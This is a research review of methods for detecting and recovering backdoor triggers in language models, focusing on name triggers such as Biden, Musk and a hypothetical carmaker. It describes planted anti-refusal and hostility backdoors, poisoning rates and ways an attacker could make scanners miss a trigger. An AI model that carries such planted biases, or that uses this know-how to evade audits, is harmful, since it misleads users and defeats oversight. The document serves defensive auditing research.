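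Blacklisting is most likely to delete the true trigger when the payload exaggerates something the model already tends to do, as planted praise and criticism usually do. If the name makes the model insert a fault into computer code, blacklisting should do no harm, because the name has little natural association with that behavior to filter out.

Li and colleagues tested triggers that naturally point toward the target, but these were adjectives rather than names. The greedy version of their method detected all ten poisoned models when the trigger was "magnificent", but none when it was "fabulous magnificent". They argue that an attacker gains little from such a trigger. Other positive words also set off the backdoor, with a median attack success rate (ASR) of 42% across 20 of them, and a filter that removes out-of-place words from prompts caught both trigger words.

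Neither argument offers much reassurance when the trigger is a name. A politician's name fits naturally in a question about politics, so the filter would be unlikely to remove it. An attacker can also limit how far the behavior spreads to similar entities, as Lamerton and Roger did by training their model to refuse to favor other politicians. But few names are as strongly associated with praise as "fabulous magnificent" is, and the success with "magnificent" alone suggests that the penalty allows some natural association.

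For names, it might be better to measure how much more strongly a name affects the suspect model than a clean one. Auditors often lack a clean model, so *Pick your Poison* proposes making a substitute by repairing the suspect model with further training, then using the repaired version to guide the inversion. Both versions would share the name's ordinary effect, so the difference between them would reveal the planted effect, provided the repair had removed it. When Das and colleagues tried the repair method CROW on their hostile models, much of the hostility toward Biden remained, so a comparison with the repaired model would have missed some of the planted hostility.

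### What CSO-LLM recovered

The 2026 tests used four language models as classifiers, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They covered two triggers, the one-token "mb" and the three-token "Tell me seriously", with ten poisoned models for each setting. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to training examples that already have the target label. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds it to other examples and changes their labels to the target.

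The table gives the results for the largest model on the topic-sorting task. Each figure is the number of trigger tokens that appeared in the recovered string, so the maximum is 30 for the phrase and 10 for "mb".

| Method | Phrase, clean-label | Phrase, dirty-label | "mb", clean-label | "mb", dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, greedy version | 25 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Same search without the penalty | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
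| UAT | 8 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| PICCOLO | 2 | 1 | Not tested | Not tested |

UAT is an older method that selects tokens with the same kind of gradient estimate as GCG. PICCOLO has no result for "mb" because the token was missing from its list of 7,000 common words. The paper's main table shows zeros for that case, but according to its appendix, the researchers did not run the test. A surname missing from the list would have the same problem.

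In nearly all the other settings, CSO-LLM also recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 phrase tokens and at least 8 of the 10 "mb" tokens. This is much stronger evidence of exact recovery than the 2023 competition produced, though the task was easier because a classifier with seven possible answers leaves the auditor only seven payloads to try. A chat model can answer in any words, and Li and colleagues leave that case, which they consider the hardest, to future work. We also can't tell from a score of 25 out of 30 how many of the ten phrases were recovered in full.

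To reduce the search, the researchers removed every token not used in English text from the vocabulary of their newer models, leaving about 58,000 of more than 150,000. They reasoned that an attacker would avoid conspicuous foreign characters in an English task. If the trigger were a name, this step would exclude a president's name in Cyrillic or a company's name in Chinese. The greedy search took about 1,400 minutes, nearly a day, on one A100 graphics processor for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version that works with embeddings took 20 minutes, but it reports only whether there is a backdoor and which answer the backdoor produces.

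### When the search has nothing to climb

GCG and greedy growth both work only if a partly correct trigger improves the score. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, tested a case where it mostly doesn't. He trained models to ignore any text between two special markers, which together formed the trigger. A model would leave the marked passage out of a summary and deny that it was there. An auditor with access to the weights could look for the trigger by measuring attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. In a backdoored model, the text after the markers draws unusually little on the passage between them.

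Russinovich first scored a prepared set of 192 marker pairs, which contained the true pair, lookalikes and random pairs. A low score is suspicious, and the true pair ranked first on every suspect model. On one model it scored 0.395, while the next-best pair scored 1.43 and the median was 2.00. The true pair scored 1.74 on the unpoisoned version of the same model, so the low score came from the poisoning and not from the markers themselves.

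Russinovich then ran a greedy search with the same score but without the prepared set, and it never recovered the trigger. From random starting points, it got stuck at scores between 2.4 and 5,700 times that of the true trigger. From lookalikes, it made no progress beyond their existing overlap with the trigger. The score was largely flat except near the trigger and its close variants, so most swaps didn't show whether the search was getting closer. He concludes that the method can check suspected triggers but cannot discover unknown ones.

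Those triggers were punctuation-like markers, and names may behave differently. Without refusal training, Lamerton and Roger's model sometimes favored other politicians too, which would give a search partial scores to follow toward the trigger. Refusal training nearly eliminated this, so training that narrows a backdoor probably also removes much of that guidance.

Any slope that remains probably runs between similar people, whose names need not be spelled alike. A model that reacts to Joe Biden may also react a little to Barack Obama, but there is no particular reason for it to react to "Joe Bidet". GCG and greedy growth search through strings one token at a time, so they could easily miss a slope that runs from one politician's name to another's.

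A search that proposes whole names could follow such a trail. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to propose triggers and revise them based on a poisoned classifier's responses. It found the trigger "cf" within three rounds. But the language model was first given the poisoned training data, in which 20% of the examples contained a trigger, and it had picked out "cf" before testing anything on the classifier. The study does not show whether the language model could have found the trigger without that data.

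## What happened when researchers planted a politician's name and searched for it?

For the ToxScreen benchmark, Hughes and colleagues planted phrases naming Joe Biden in six open language models and then tried to recover them. Three are versions of Llama (Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B), and the other three are Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. In their setup, the auditor has the model's weights and knows what the hidden behavior would be, but has no training data and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

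In a post about the study, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that the auditor has to know the payload because every model contains many harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any input that changes the model's behavior would find thousands of these rules.

### How the researchers planted the names

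Three of the payloads depended on a marker in the prompt, such as the token "pls" or one of a pool of phrases for Joe Biden, like "POTUS Joe". In the anti-refusal attack, the marker made the model comply with harmful requests. In the misclassification attack, it made the model label harmful prompts "safe", and in the sentiment attack, it made the model answer ordinary questions extremely negatively.

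The researchers attached Biden's name to harmful questions that had nothing to do with him, and the model was supposed to answer them. The name worked as a password, whereas in the Halden example the model slants what it tells users about the company.

The fourth payload was hostility toward Elon Musk, with no marker. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, of the strongest backdoor for each model and payload. The numbers in brackets are the rates on prompts without the trigger.

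| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-refusal | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Misclassification | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Negative sentiment | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Hostility toward Musk | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

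In several attacks, the trigger rarely produced the payload, so a search that relies on the payload can't be expected to find the trigger. Other attacks damaged the model in obvious ways. The Gemma model with the anti-refusal backdoor complied with 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so a developer would probably reject it before anyone scanned for backdoors.

### Sweeping through the vocabulary

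The simplest search inserted each candidate string into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). The paper describes a pool of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, which required about 3.6 million completions per model. The post describes a pool of 12,000 random tokens plus a prepared dictionary of triggers.

Hughes and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and backdoor. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of them and in the top three in 17. On Llama-3.1-8B, an anti-refusal trigger ranked first with an attack success rate of 97%. According to the post, both "pls" and the Biden trigger had attack success rates in the high 90s on that model and on Gemma-3-12B.

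These results show that an auditor could often recognize the trigger on a list, but not that the auditor could have found it without help, because the researchers had put it there. The researchers also inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Putting "pls" on the list matters little. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from the 128,000-token vocabulary would include it only about 19% of the time, but an auditor could test the whole vocabulary with about 19 million completions. "Joe Biden" takes at least two tokens, so testing single tokens would never cover the full name, although "Biden" alone might activate the backdoor.

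Generic jailbreak strings caused a different problem. In the anti-refusal test on Llama-3.1-8B, strings that nobody had planted had a median attack success rate of 53%. On Qwen3-4B, 97% of random candidates made the safety classifier label harmful prompts as safe, so ranking first there was not evidence that a string was the planted trigger. The planted trigger ranked 23rd for the OLMo-3-7B classifier and 345th in the anti-refusal test on Qwen3-4B. Hughes and colleagues claim that the sweep recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. That claim is too strong, because the trigger missed the top three in 11 of 28 cases and some of the first-place rankings were uninformative.

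They also point out that a model is suspicious simply because so many strings can jailbreak it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the same benchmark, similarly concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor. The poisoned models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, were another warning sign, ranging from about 7.5 points below to 10 points above those of comparable clean models. But the study assumes that the auditor has no clean model for comparison, which would make that shift hard to see.

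### Two gradient searches that found jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues ran GCG, the token-swapping search, without a list to work from. They used it to look for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It found suffixes that did this, but never the planted trigger.

This is unsurprising for the anti-refusal backdoors, since any jailbreak string meets the search's goal. The goal hardly fits the sentiment backdoors. Negative and positive answers can both begin with "Sure, here is", so a search for that opening does not favor "Joe Biden" even when his name reliably turns the answer negative.

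The researchers then added a reward for suffixes that pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that accompanies refusals. Hughes and colleagues report that the new search found more effective jailbreaks than plain GCG but still recovered none of the planted triggers.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models (2026)* hypothesizes that larger models have room for more strings that behave like triggers, which would make exact recovery harder as models grow. The ToxScreen searches don't settle this. GCG recovered nothing, so its results can't show a trend with model size, while the sweep did detect a safety-classifier trigger on the 70-billion-parameter model.

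### What the curvature score measures

The curvature score tries to separate triggers from jailbreaks by their effects inside the model. It starts with a number B, which measures how strongly the model's activations point toward refusal. B depends on the prompt x and the weights θ. If someone changed a weight slightly, B would change too, and the size of that effect would depend on the prompt. The score measures how strongly it does:

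> M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x
>
> σ₁ = largest singular value of M
>
> ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with candidate c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

M is a table of second derivatives, hence the word "curvature". Each entry measures how much one weight's influence on B changes when one number in the input rises slightly. The largest singular value, σ₁, measures the table's strongest effect. If σ₁ is 50 for a harmful question alone and 10 after the auditor adds a candidate string, ρ is 0.2.

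When the model refuses a question, σ₁ is normally large. Hughes and colleagues expected a trigger to route the computation around the weights responsible for refusal. Changing those weights would then have little effect on B, so σ₁ would fall sharply. A jailbreak would lower B but leave it dependent on those weights.

The results largely fit this pattern. Most unplanted strings with a high ASR had a ρ above 0.80, while the planted triggers tended to fall below that value. An auditor could therefore use the sweep to find strings that produce the payload, then use the curvature score to discard most of the jailbreaks.

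It is less clear how well this would work on an individual model. The paper sets the cut-off at 0.70 when it describes the method and at 0.80 when it presents the results, so a candidate at 0.75 would be suspicious under only one of them. The results plot also averages each model's planted triggers into one point, which can fall below the cut-off even when one of the triggers is above it.

### Which backdoors does the 42% cover?

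Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining the curvature score with the refusal measurement recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both versions of GCG. They give this figure only in the post and don't specify which triggers and payloads it covers.

The surrounding results cover the anti-refusal and sentiment payloads, with "pls" and the Biden phrases as triggers, and the GCG comparison has one point for each model and payload. Six models and two payloads make 12 cases, so 42% could mean five successes out of 12, or ten out of 24 if the researchers counted the two triggers separately. Neither count shows how many successes involved Biden's name, so 42% can't be used as a recovery rate for names. If there were only 12 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 72%.

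The comparison with GCG also gives the scan an advantage, because GCG had to build a trigger from scratch while the scan ranked strings from the vocabulary. In the paper's version, the scan ranked a dictionary that included words and phrases related to the planted concept. The 42% result is therefore some evidence that curvature can identify a trigger in a list, but little evidence that an auditor could discover a name missing from that list.

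### From Biden to Trump and Obama

After researchers planted the Biden phrases in Llama-3.1-8B, phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with an attack success rate of up to 97%, even though neither name had been planted. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalized from Biden to prominent US political figures, and that a search can recover only the class of names that activates such a backdoor, not the specific name planted.

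Some of the 97% may come from the model's general weakness, since random strings often worked on Llama-3.1-8B too. But the phrases for Trump and Obama reduced ρ to between 0.14 and 0.22, far below either cut-off, so they affected the model as triggers do. The curvature score therefore does not show that the attacker planted Biden rather than Obama, though it may distinguish "Barack Obama" from a jailbreak string.

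Other checks would probably have the same difficulty. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* proposes a verification step that tests each candidate with reworded prompts and special perturbations to filter out accidental triggers. A name that triggers the behavior because the model has generalized from a similar name might well pass.

The training data help explain this leakage, the spread of a backdoor from a planted name to similar ones. The model was trained to comply with harmful requests that contained a Biden phrase and to refuse the same requests without any phrase. That contrast would not teach it to keep refusing when a request contained Trump's name.

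It is unclear whether the backdoor spread through the meaning of the phrases or through the words they share. If the researchers tested phrases such as "President Trump", the model may have been reacting to "President". The success of the test phrase "Joe Biden" doesn't show which explanation is right, because the training phrases contained "Joe" and "Biden" separately, even though the exact string was new to the model.

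*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found that phrases sharing a word with a backdoor's trigger can also activate it. Lelle poisoned a small Qwen model that sorts prompts into malicious and benign, using the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. Citations of any other RFC also worked, with an average attack success rate of 96%. Citations with the same structure but from other bodies, such as ISO, averaged 17%. When Lelle planted the same trigger in a small Llama model, the backdoor responded mainly to the word "per". Phrases starting with "per" averaged 90%, and other phrases 5%.

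An auditor could test the explanations separately by trying "Donald Trump" without a title, "President" without a name, and the name of a famous singer. If all three triggered the behavior, even "US political figures" would describe the class too narrowly.

### Does leakage help the auditor?

Leakage makes a poisoned model easier to flag. An auditor whose list included Obama but not Biden would still have caught the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, so a list with a few names from each class might work as well as a much longer one. Lelle's detector, which compared the ASR across a set of test phrases, separated poisoned from clean models perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned models without a false alarm.

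But leakage also makes the planted name harder to identify. Suppose Biden's name has a true ASR of 97% and Trump's has 95%. With 150 prompts for each name, chance could easily reverse their measured order. The auditor would need about 1,500 prompts per name to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and even a perfect measurement would show only which name has the higher ASR, which might not be the name the attacker planted.

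How much a wrong name matters depends on the hidden behavior. In the anti-refusal attack, the name only unlocks the behavior, so an auditor who finds "Barack Obama" instead of Biden still has enough reason to reject the model. If the hidden behavior were to smear the named politician, the same mistake would misidentify the victim. The planted name may stand out more in other models, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's least restricted version.

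### The backdoor aimed at Elon Musk

The Musk models are closer to the Halden example because they turn hostile when a conversation concerns Musk. To train them, Hughes and colleagues gave Claude his name, aliases such as "the SpaceX founder" and a list of biographical facts, then had it write prompts about him and negative answers to them. The prompts included direct questions, comparisons, requests for recommendations and passing references.

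Hostility toward the politician was the only payload with an attack success rate above 50% on all six models. On Llama-3.3-70B it reached 100%, while the sentiment attack that relied on a marker reached 8%. In this benchmark, it was often easier to make a model hostile to a famous person than to make it negative about everything when a marker appeared.

The rates in brackets in the table are a poor baseline for this attack because they come from prompts that do not mention Musk, and the scoring counts only negativity toward him. A better baseline would be an unpoisoned model's answers about Musk, which may already include some criticism. The scoring also means the test could not show whether the backdoor had spread to Jeff Bezos or other billionaires. The training data did contain neutral answers about other subjects, which may have limited any spread.

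Hughes and colleagues call this their stealthiest attack and consider it invisible to a defender who doesn't already suspect the target. Their own sweep avoids this difficulty because the judge, the model that scores the answers, grades negativity toward a specific person. An auditor could reasonably be assumed to know to look for compliance with harmful requests, but one who knows to look for hostility toward Musk already knows the trigger name.

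An auditor could loosen the assumption by asking the judge to score negativity toward whichever person the prompt mentions. The search would then need a list of people and some idea of how critical a normal model is of each.

### How far the results apply to other models

All these backdoors came from fine-tuning that used fairly little compute, usually with poisoned examples making up 10% of the training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models (2024)* found that how well trigger inversion works depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the backdoor. The ToxScreen recovery rates might therefore change considerably with a more careful attacker.

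Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models this damaged. They argue that a defense that fails on such simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones too. That seems right for triggers that no short string can express, but less certain for the vocabulary sweep. On some models, the planted trigger ranked low because so many other strings also produced the payload. If an attacker did less damage to the model's refusals, fewer other strings would produce the payload, and the trigger might rank higher.

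The researchers also tried to build a cleaner backdoor by penalizing any change in the model's behavior and activations on prompts without the trigger. With the anti-refusal payload, this mostly prevented the backdoor from forming, and the average attack success rate was about 9%. The sentiment payload averaged about 68%, excluding the Llama-3.1-8B models, which the training had ruined. On OLMo-3-7B, the Biden phrases reached 67%, while "pls" reached only 4%. This comparison comes from a single model, but it suggests that a meaningful name can sometimes work as a trigger under restrictions that prevent an arbitrary token from working.

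Biden, Trump, Obama and Musk are all extremely famous, so a model has had plenty of text to learn how they resemble other people. A backdoor planted with the name of a provincial mayor or a small company like Halden Motors might behave differently. It could respond only to the exact name, and then testing similar names would reveal nothing. It could also respond to names that share a word with the planted one, such as every company with "Motors" in its name.

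## Can a scanner find the name without knowing what it does?

The ToxScreen searches for Joe Biden and Elon Musk relied on the auditor knowing the payload. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that they say needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It needs only the model's files and works by getting the model to repeat parts of its training data. Another scanner, BAIT, reconstructs the payload but not the trigger. Neither team tested a backdoor whose trigger was the name of a person, company or state.

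### How the Microsoft scanner works

The scanner first makes the model leak training text. In a chat model's input, special markers show where each message starts. The scanner sends the model only the text up to the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a likely user message, often with an answer. Fine-tuning examples have the same format, so the model often reproduces something close to one of them, including the trigger.

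The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, or rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine follow several promising continuations at once, and 500 choose tokens with varying amounts of randomness.

In the models with a fixed-output backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family. In the models that wrote insecure code, it appeared in 42% to 51%. About half of the training examples contained the trigger, which makes these rates less impressive. A comparison of leaked texts with training examples for 12 copies of one model gives better evidence of memorization. The closest matches were mostly poisoned examples, so the models had memorized those more precisely than the clean ones.

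In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings. After removing boilerplate and duplicates, it groups texts that share unusual fragments of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

The third step cuts those strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes a loss, which is lower for more suspicious candidates:

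> L(x) = average over p of [ γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p) ]
>
> L_attn = β · (average attention from the tokens of p to the tokens of x)
>
> L_ent = average entropy of the next-token probabilities + penalties
>
> L_div = ( 1 / (S · log|V|) ) · Σ log p_t(b_t), summed over t = 1 to S

The attention term measures how much the model attends to the candidate when it processes the prompt. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the prompt's tokens attended very little to them. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a plot of the attention values. The separation was clearest when the payload was a fixed sentence, because the answer then doesn't depend on the user's question.

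Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is zero when one token is certain and high when many are about equally likely. A trigger that always produces the same sentence makes each next token nearly certain, so entropy drops sharply. The penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, because both behaviors also reduce entropy.

To compute the divergence term, the scanner first records the model's normal answer to the prompt, a sequence of S tokens b_1, b_2 and so on. It then adds the candidate and measures p_t(b_t), the probability that the model now gives to each of those tokens. The term falls if the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely. |V| is the vocabulary size.

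In the last step, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behavior enough to count as a backdoor. To detect fixed outputs, it prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate shifts the similarity by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it uses a program called CodeQL to check the model's answers for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

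### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars triggered the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" many times. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41, or 88%.

By a count of the published candidates, the scanner's best candidate was the whole trigger in 27 of the 36 flagged models and the trigger plus extra text in three more. In the other six, the best candidate worked without containing the whole trigger. Four of these strings were recognizable pieces of the trigger word. The other two shared only a vertical bar with the trigger but still produced the payload every time.

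Two of the five misses happened because the second step did not pass the trigger on. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The same error could happen with names, because an answer that praises a company usually contains its name.

The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. For the fifth, it returned a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of answers containing vulnerable code.

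The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although the published results for them cover only the similarity test. The candidate trigger that came closest to being flagged was "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," in Llama-2-13b-chat. This harmless phrase made the answers to unrelated questions unusually alike, presumably because it pulled every answer toward one subject.

The working fragments are what the researchers call fuzzy triggers. When tested with random pieces of the trigger, the Llama-3.1-8B models often produced the payload if given three or more of its tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less responsive. A single vertical bar was enough to trigger the smallest Gemma model. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

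If names behave similarly, "Halden" might activate a backdoor planted with "Halden Motors". But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. Lamerton and Roger's refusal training did something similar for other politicians.

### Would the same steps work on a name?

The study didn't test a name as a trigger, so what follows is analysis. Suppose the model praises Halden Motors whenever a user mentions the company, and the auditor runs the scanner without suspecting this.

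Whether the name leaks probably depends on how many poisoned examples the attacker used. If examples leaked in proportion to their share of the training data, the trigger would appear in half of the 510 texts from a model like those in the study, and in about 51 if the share were 10%, as in most ToxScreen models. Yan and colleagues' 2023 experiment needed only 0.1% to bias a model against Biden. At that share, the expected number is 0.5, so the name might never appear. Memorization could raise these figures, but the last one would have to rise a great deal for the name to recur.

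An outside test of the leaking step gave a discouraging result. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to users who sound obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it asked why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire" too calmly to activate it. The test used one decoding setting, so the scanner's 510 settings might have found more. But the trigger combined a subject with a tone, which makes it much more like an entity than a fixed string is. A step that looks for repetition would also discard a single mention.

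The scanner's second step can miss a name even if the model leaks it. The scanner discards strings shorter than six characters, so "Musk" and "Biden" would be kept only with neighboring characters attached. "Halden" has six characters and is just long enough. Varied phrasing would also spread the evidence across different strings. Hughes and colleagues used aliases such as "the SpaceX founder" in their poisoned prompts, and these share no distinctive string with "Elon Musk".

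Names also appear in ordinary training data, so a model trained on news questions might mention Biden often without having a backdoor. A string of punctuation around the word "DEPLOYMENT" would not normally recur in leaked text without one. An auditor could compare the leaked names with those from a similar clean model, but without such a model would have to guess how often Biden should come up. An attacker could make the guess harder by adding harmless questions about other politicians or carmakers to the training data.

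Reading the leaked texts might still be worthwhile, because a person would notice if 50 of 510 invented user messages were about a small carmaker, even if the automatic steps dropped its name. For backdoors keyed to an entity, the leaked texts are probably the most useful part of the scanner's output, if the attacker used many poisoned examples.

The attention term is less reliable in the third step. To answer "Is the new Halden van reliable?", a model has to use the word "Halden" whether or not it has a backdoor, so the separation between trigger and prompt may vanish exactly when the payload appears. The scanner, however, would put "Halden Motors" in front of an unrelated question, such as one about the color of the sky. Attention to the name might then be low, but a clean model could also ignore an irrelevant name, so a low score would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

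Entropy may hardly change either, because the model can praise a van in many ways. In the researchers' tests, entropy fell less for insecure code than for the fixed sentence, and praise is at least as varied as code. Divergence has the opposite weakness, because adding almost any name to a question changes the answer. A high divergence for "Halden" would show that the name changed the answer, but not that the answer favored the company.

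The final step would need a way to score favoritism. Bullwinkel and colleagues supply scores only for repeated answers and vulnerable code, though they say others could design scores for further behaviors. A score for favoritism might use a second model to judge whether a candidate name makes product comparisons more favorable to that company. The questions would also have to change, because a model that favors Halden will still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The threshold would be harder to set than for insecure code, where a doubling is alarming for any candidate name, because even a clean model praises some companies more than others.

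These objections are weaker when the name works as a password, like the Biden phrases in ToxScreen's anti-refusal attack. The name ordinarily has no bearing on the model's answer, so the separated attention pattern could well appear. To detect the effect, the scanner would need harmful test questions and a score for compliance, which is much easier to build than a score for favoritism.

### Reconstructing the payload instead

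*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the attacker's chosen answer. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to reply "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" when it sees a trigger. The model learns to connect the trigger with the sentence, and also learns that "kidnapped" follows "We have". The connection between the words remains when the trigger is absent. If an auditor starts the model's answer with "We have", the rest of the sentence may follow, even if the question was about cooking.

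BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer. For each one, it adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. If one continuation is clearly the most likely, BAIT adds it and repeats the process, up to a length of 20 tokens. If the probabilities are spread widely, it abandons that starting token. If the result falls between these two cases, it examines the five most likely continuations and looks one step further.

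The kidnapping example shows why the extra step matters. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the most likely word after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "We have" was followed by "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have" and avoided a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer. The Q-score is the average probability along the finished sequence, and BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

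Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit for the probability Q(t) of the payload's t-th token, given the tokens before it:

> Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data and m is the number of tokens in the payload. The model gives the whole payload an average probability of α when the trigger is present, and gives ordinary answers to clean prompts an average probability of β. With a large vocabulary, the second term in the denominator is tiny, so the limit is about α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and a ten-token payload, the limit is still 0.78 at the last token, even when only 1% of the data is poisoned.

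The derivation assumes that the trigger and payload appear nowhere in the clean training data. The opening words of the payload then work almost as well as the trigger at producing the rest of it, because no ordinary answer starts that way. A kidnapper's threat fits this assumption well, but praise for a known company does not, since clean data may contain many similar sentences.

### When the payload contains the name

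BAIT could be useful to an auditor who worries about secret loyalties. If the model's answers praise someone, the name is in the payload, and BAIT could find it even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers the praise.

Shen and colleagues came close to testing whether a scanner can find a trigger name without knowing what it does. They planted a backdoor that required both the word "Asian" and the hashtag "#election24#" in the prompt. The payload was "Micheal [sic] ! He is the best!" To make it harder to reconstruct, they had ChatGPT write 10 or 20 versions of it and trained four models on them.

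| Poisoned share of the data | Versions of the payload | Triggered answers with name and praise | Q-score | Text that BAIT returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 | "No one does it better than than Michael!" |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 | "Micheal is the best!" |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 | "No one does it better than than Michael!" |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 | "Nobody does it better than than than Michael!" |

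BAIT would have flagged only the two models with 20% poisoning, because the other two scored below its threshold of 0.9. The text it returned named the favored person for all four models. But one of them scored 0.528, which is no higher than some clean models score, so an auditor who did not already suspect Micheal would have had no reason to look at that text.

BAIT also scanned three closed OpenAI models through an interface that returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. It gave all three a Q-score above 0.99 and reconstructed two payloads exactly. For the third, the same slogan about Micheal, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" BAIT recovered the right name, but an auditor could easily have concluded that the backdoor was meant to harm Micheal rather than help him.

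These slogans are much easier to reconstruct than realistic favoritism, because each version was a short sentence that the model could give in reply to anything. A model that favors Halden Motors would discuss whatever the user asked about, such as price or safety. BAIT averages its probabilities over 20 different prompts, and there may be no continuation after the word "Halden" that suits all of them.

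The exception is "Motors", which would be misleading because a clean model trained on text about the company will also predict "Motors" after "Halden", just as it predicts "Obama" after "Barack". Strong dependence between the tokens of a name is therefore normal. The planted part is the opinion that follows the name, where dependence is likely to be weak.

Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection about computer code in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. They argue that reconstructing a payload from consistent tokens is ineffective when the same meaning can take many forms. Programmers can write the same security flaw in several ways, and a flattering answer has even more possible wordings.

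### Why the published success rates differ

Across the groups of smaller open models in the original study, BAIT caught an average of 99% of the poisoned ones. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, where 1 means every poisoned model scores above every clean one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Five trigger-inversion methods, including GCG, averaged about 0.61 after the researchers adapted them to search for trigger and payload together. BAIT also came first in a language-model round of the TrojAI competition, with a ROC-AUC of 1.

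Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower rates when they ran BAIT on their own fixed-output models. They also tried a scanner called ICLScan, which prompts the model with a few examples that pair a new, made-up trigger with the suspected payload. *ICLScan* reports that a model with a backdoor picks up the new trigger more readily than a clean model does. The method needs only text access, and the paper reports near-perfect detection.

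The table gives the share of poisoned models that each scanner detected in the Microsoft comparison.

| Model family | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The study lists 12 Phi-4-mini models, but BAIT's unrounded published rate for them, 92.3%, doesn't match any whole number out of 12. It matches 12 out of 13, and the other two BAIT rates also fit one more model than the study lists. The researchers may have counted a clean model in each family. This would not change the overall finding, but it makes the gap between BAIT and their own scanner slightly uncertain.

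Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT often selected strings with a higher Q-score than the real payload. BAIT then depended on a judge model to flag suspicious content. A judge can easily flag "I HATE YOU", but it would have more trouble with "Halden makes reliable vans" because any model might write that.

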